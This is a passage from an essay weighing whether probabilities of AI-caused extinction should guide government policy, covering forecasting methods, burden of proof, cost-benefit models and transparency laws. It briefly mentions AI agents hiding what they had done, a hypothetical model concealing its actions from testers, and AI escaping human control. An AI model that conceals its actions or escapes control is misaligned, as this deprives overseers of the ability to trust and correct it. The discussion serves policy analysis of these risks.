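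Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker of finding it implausible, at each new generation of GPT models since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. A fair comparison would need a full list of both sides' predictions, compiled by someone who didn't already know which had come true.

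## Whether such probabilities should guide public policy

People who choose their careers based on a forecast about AI mostly risk their own time and money, but a government that acts on the same forecast can ban products, fine companies and spend the taxes of people who think the forecast is wrong. This difference is the main subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, which also contains their argument about scoring rare events. They don't object to academics or companies using forecasts of extinction, but they think a government needs a better reason to restrict people.

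### Three routes to a probability

If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask when the subject is AI, because most percentages they see are based on a method. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers in the same city. The estimate may shift by about a fifth depending on which drivers the insurer chooses, but it is still accurate enough to set a premium. Even unusual political events can be compared with past ones. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced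 change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Sherlock Holmes gives exact odds of catching a burglar because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for one hidden jewel. Asteroid risk is one of the few real cases where this is possible. Astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have recorded to large ones that nobody has seen, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

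Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the remaining method, subjective judgement, isn't really separate, because a forecaster's intuition still has to draw on past cases or on theory. The only difference, in their view, is that the forecaster doesn't have to explain the reasoning. Carlsmith's report is a partial exception because he explains his reasoning at length, but the probability he gives each premise is still a judgement.

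Another problem, raised by one of the essay's readers, is that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a p(doom) already includes some guess about what people will do. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth and engineers are certain to deflect it. The chance of an impact is then close to zero, but canceling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. We can at least calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, but it is hard even to describe that case for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

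### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. Such a ban limits the freedom of people who would have used those models, and the government owes them a better explanation than the median estimate from a forecasting tournament. Whoever wants the restriction must therefore provide the evidence for it.

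The principle is attractive, but letting companies go ahead is also a policy. Someone who thinks a product has a 10% chance of killing them can reasonably reject the belief that it is safe, and nobody asked for their consent either. Liberal states do restrict people who endanger others, such as drunk drivers, but they can justify those restrictions to drivers with crash statistics, and no comparable statistics exist for AI catastrophe.

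Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. Another reader questioned how they could be confident about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk if nobody can estimate it. A Metaculus staff member similarly replied that anyone who calls a risk "negligible", or a policy suitable for "a range" of risks, has an estimate in mind, and that giving a number would let other people see what it is.

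The same reply uses the Russian invasion of Ukraine to defend forecasts of events with no good reference class. In December 2021 the crowd on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34%. It rose to 45% in late January and 70% by February 11, while some commentators were still saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24. The rising forecast gave governments a warning that conflicting articles did not. But wars are much more common than extinctions, and this forecast could be checked within weeks. The example supports asking forecasters about early signs of danger from AI more than it supports relying on their figure for 2100.

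In 2023 Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. He was replying to Cowen, who had stressed how little anyone can foresee about a change as large as AI. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a huge alien starship on its way to Earth. Hardly anyone would be reassured by the lack of a base rate for what alien starships do.

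Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue that AI is safe because it is unpredictable, so they avoid the fallacy in its plain form. Still, a government that waits for a well-founded probability will act much as if the risk were zero in the meantime. The aliens in Alexander's example have been sighted, unlike those in Narayanan and Kapoor's. AI resembles Alexander's example in that companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people, although that alone doesn't show how likely such systems are to do harm.

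### When a low bar is enough

Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the burden of proof falls on those who would ignore the risk. The more disastrous a failure would be, he argues, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge centres that study such risks, was responding to an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

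He compares this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the rubber seals could fail and kill the crew. On the freezing night before the launch, they argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled them after one NASA official said he was appalled and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. When the physicist Richard Feynman later asked NASA engineers about the risk, they put it at about 1 in 100 per launch, a thousand times the official estimate.

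Price admits that the cases differ. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about a technology that nobody has built yet. He also considers the objection that imagining a big enough disaster would justify forbidding anything, as in Pascal's mugging, and answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

His principle and Narayanan and Kapoor's can both be right, because they apply to different decisions. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Investigating a danger is like admitting a patient with chest pains, because a false alarm does little harm, while banning a technology is closer to convicting a defendant. The dispute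 is hardest over measures in between, such as the short delay the Thiokol engineers wanted.

In one passage, Price goes further. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. No forecaster could show that an AI system met that standard, because extinction forecasts are so hard to test. The limit also leaves out what people would gain from the technology.

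### Narayanan and Kapoor since 2024

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still listed their argument about probabilities as foundational in *At a glance*, an index of their main essays. That year, Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about", but that AI would take decades to transform society.

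*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues that a policy needs stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Licensing every new model would do badly by these criteria, and voluntary testing before release would do much better. The paper accepts that such testing could give defenders time to prepare.

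Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks, whoever carries them out. They argue that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would delay their spread by only a few months, because open models follow closely behind the best closed ones, and that society will need the defences anyway. Governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws, for example, or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

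This argument works well for criminals and hostile states. It is weaker for an AI system that escapes human control, because better passwords and DNA screening would block only some of the ways such a system could do damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) do take seriously the possibility that AI could create this danger by automating AI research. Their new research organisation will test whether AI can do so, partly to get early warning. Their first results suggested that it could not yet automate open-ended research projects.

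### What a 1% risk is worth

A government that does want to use a probability doesn't need 10^52 future lives to get a large answer. American agencies value safety rules at about $10 million per statistical life. The term doesn't refer to any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

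**$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person**

For 340 million Americans, this comes to $34 trillion, more than a year of the country's GDP, but that is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99% is worth $1,000 per person, and one that does not lower the risk is worth nothing, even if the danger is real.

The same price gives the smallest reduction in risk that would repay a given cost. The costs here are only examples.

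| One-off cost to the United States | Reduction in risk that repays it |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 |
| 5% of a year's GDP | 1 in 2,400 |

These thresholds combine Price's low bar for cheap precautions with a higher one for expensive policies. They leave out harms that are hard to measure in money, such as lost freedom, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern.

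### Jones's model of safety spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) builds on the $100,000 figure. That is more than the average American's share of GDP, about $85,000, but it pays for protecting all the decades a person has left. Spread over twenty years, it is 5% to 6% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

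His model then allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. Its main version makes these assumptions:

- There is a single 1% chance of extinction, ten years from now.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and spending another year's would remove half of what was left.
- People care only about their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

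Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That totals 1.58 years of GDP and leaves a risk of 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^1.58, or 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with other values for the inputs. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%. The best amount was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

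These amounts look too high on his own assumptions. Ten years at 15.8% would cost the average person about $134,000, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

If we count the sacrifice in all ten years, the same assumptions justify no spending until the risk reaches about 2.4%. Jones's 15.8% becomes the answer for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% he gives for a risk of 0.5% becomes the answer for 5%. The case for heavy spending therefore still holds for anyone who thinks the surveys' medians of 5% and 10% describe the coming decade, though the main survey question had no deadline. It fails for someone who puts the risk at 1%, unless spending reduces the risk more than Jones assumes. It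 might, at least at first, because his assumption that $29 trillion would remove only a quarter of the total risk is a guess, and the first few billion dollars could go to unusually good projects.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Besides spending on safety, a government could try to prevent the most powerful AI systems from being built. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a government acting for everyone's benefit should accept in exchange for economic growth. In their main example, AI takes over decision-making and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but everyone dies immediately if the AI's goals are wrong. The model discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

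The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model also determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

| Risk aversion | Value of ever more consumption | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Rises without limit | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | Rises by the same amount with each doubling | 45% |
| 1.5 | Approaches a ceiling | 0.28% |
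| 2 | Approaches a ceiling faster | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave and gives them 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) But raising the value from 1 to 2, both of which they treat as reasonable, changes the answer by a factor of about 40,000.

Another, less visible assumption, inferred from the results, is that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to stay alive, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. With a risk aversion of 1.5, we would then already have 99.5% of the most welfare that consumption could provide, so abundance is worth almost no risk in the model. If survival took $940 a year instead, the same formula would allow a risk of 8.8%. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could lengthen lives. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI would reduce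 mortality, people might reasonably accept fairly large risks.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1, the government would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in the model grows so fast that people would be back at today's level in about seven years.

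They say that even a p(doom) as low as that of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who puts it below 0.01%, would justify paying at least 10% of consumption. But their calculation uses a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after fifty years, or about 2% in total. Elsewhere, they reach 0.01% for LeCun by assuming that an AI takeover is very unlikely, but the payment calculation doesn't include that assumption.

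They conclude from these results that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". It may be, but the amount worth paying to remove all of the risk can't establish that, because it doesn't show how much of the risk more spending would remove. A family might give everything it owns for a cure for a fatal illness and still be right to refuse to pay for a treatment that doesn't work.

### The costs of waiting

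If AI would save lives, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should give these people much more weight than benefits that may arrive over billions of years. He argues that experts who have studied housing for decades still disagree about what a policy will do in twenty years, and that nobody would start a disastrous war because they had calculated that it would bring benefits in a billion years. He thinks the same reasoning applies to AI.

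The usual reply is that extinction is different because it ends everything. Barnett answers that an asteroid would leave a dead planet, whereas machines that killed humanity could build their own civilisation. He would consider that a terrible disaster for eight billion people, but not the loss of all future value. His argument depends on whether such a civilisation would contain anything worthwhile. He thinks doubts about machine consciousness are confused, but many people have them. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers outcomes that leave a future, but a drastically worse one.

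Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. But he would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one point, because nearly a billion people would die of disease and old age while they waited.

His second example is more evenly balanced than it looks. One percentage point corresponds to 83 million of the people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 600 million over the ten years. The delay would therefore lose more lives than it saves only if AI would have prevented more than about one in seven of those deaths. Barnett expects rapid medical progress, but new treatments also need trials, factories and hospitals, so an AI system that arrived tomorrow would save few people in its first years.

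He also has an empirical argument that doesn't depend on the distant future. Cars, aircraft and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. This works for faults that people survive and notice. Barnett wrote in January 2026 that he saw no evidence that the apparent good behaviour of AI models was deceptive. The later incidents in which agents hid what they had done make it harder to rely on faults coming to light by themselves, though they don't prove that the models are secretly hostile. He is still right that a pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk, and that its supporters have to explain how people would use the extra time.

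### Policies that need no agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. The reader who objected to their confidence added that such policies should also be worth having if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor name transparency, independent auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers as areas where they agree with people far more worried than they are.

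Some states have begun by requiring transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

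A legislator who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million can support these duties because agents that break into other people's computers do harm now, and one who puts it at 20% can support them because small failures may give warning of large ones. The duties cost little enough to be worthwhile even if they don't prevent much harm. Unlike most other policies, they also produce evidence that could narrow the range of estimates.

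It is less certain whether companies will report the incidents that matter. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that state laws may be poorly suited to events like the one involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and that the European duty to report also has important limits. Incident reports also come after the event, so they don't help if the first serious failure is irreversible.

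*Radical Optionality* makes a broader case for building up governments' ability to respond before anyone knows which response they will need. That argument still depends on a probability, though only a rough one, because it assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.

The disclosure duties leave open the most contested decision, which is whether a model is safe enough to release. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, and requires it to be "foreseeable and material", but gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. Companies write their own frameworks, and publishing one doesn't establish that the risk it accepts is low enough for everyone else. Suppose a company reports that a new model concealed its actions from its testers, but wants to release it anyway. A regulator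 who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% and one who thinks it is 10% may well disagree about whether to allow the release, even after reading the same report.
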